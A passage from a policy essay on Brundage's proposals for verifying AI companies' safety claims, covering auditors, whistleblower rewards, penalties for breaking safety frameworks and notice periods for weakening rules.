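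Brundage uses "benign" to mean that an AI system or developer is not a significant danger to third parties. Outsiders would need to be confident that the developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident or let its technology be stolen. They would also need to know that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that they would have warning if it came to intend harm. His definition leaves out economic harm, so his proposal would not help anyone check a promise to share profits.

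The most convincing evidence is often secret, because publishing it would help thieves or competitors. Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could inspect the evidence and publish only their conclusions. Rivals could also exchange information in small steps, each waiting for the other to respond before revealing more. Regulators could require every company to disclose the same facts, so that no company would lose by going first.

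Inspectors already check chemical factories for weapons production without giving away trade secrets. Brundage also cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect each other's underground nuclear explosions. He wants similar high-profile trials for AI. A harder problem is that a company could show its auditors a different model from the one it uses. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, installing software that reduced emissions when it detected an official test.

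To catch this kind of cheating, Brundage proposes paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose false claims. The SEC already pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases. In the toy example of a pledge to stop training, a penalty of 40 failed to deter the insincere company when outsiders noticed only half of all breaches. If rewards for informants raised detection to 90 per cent, the expected penalty would rise from 20 to 36, just above the 33 or so needed to deter the company.

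But the reward has to be large enough to matter to an employee. If California paid 30 per cent of a $1 million fine, an informant would receive $300,000, much less than the $1.7 million in shares that Daniel Kokotajlo risked to keep his right to criticize OpenAI.

### Would heavier penalties lead companies to promise less?

A company that can be fined for breaking its safety framework has reason to include only what it is sure to do. Anthropic may have reasoned this way when it published a document under SB 53 that was thinner than its scaling policy. Congress accepted a similar argument in 1995 when it gave companies some protection from lawsuits over their forecasts. Legal force may also explain why 16 companies signed the White House commitments, which had no penalties, while none of them appears to have signed the Windfall Clause. But the clause could also cost them far more money, and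 no president asked them to sign it.

However, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the EU's code of practice in full, even though the law behind it carries fines. If they had refused, they would have had to satisfy the law another way. Companies may therefore accept enforceable promises when refusing is also costly. Nobody appears to have measured how much penalties change what AI companies promise.

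The public could be better informed even if companies made fewer promises. In the toy example, outsiders could learn something from the pledge only when the penalty was high enough to deter the insincere company from making it. But the public would lose any temporary restraint that company's pledge might have produced.

A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter commented that companies have little reason to make voluntary promises if critics dismiss each one as meaningless and then ask for another. This is a good reason for critics to give credit when a company keeps an expensive promise, but a weak argument against penalties for breaking one.

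Legislators can limit the problem by setting minimum contents for safety frameworks, so that a company cannot avoid liability by publishing almost nothing. They can also punish lies more heavily than changes of plan. An honest company can avoid a fine for misreporting a test by reporting it accurately, but a fine for abandoning a rule would also hurt an honest company that discovered the rule was wrong.

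A notice period is one compromise. A company could weaken any of its rules, but the change would take effect only six months after the company announced it. An honest company might have to follow a bad rule for those months. A company that wanted to loosen a rule a week before releasing a model would have to delay the release or openly break the rule.
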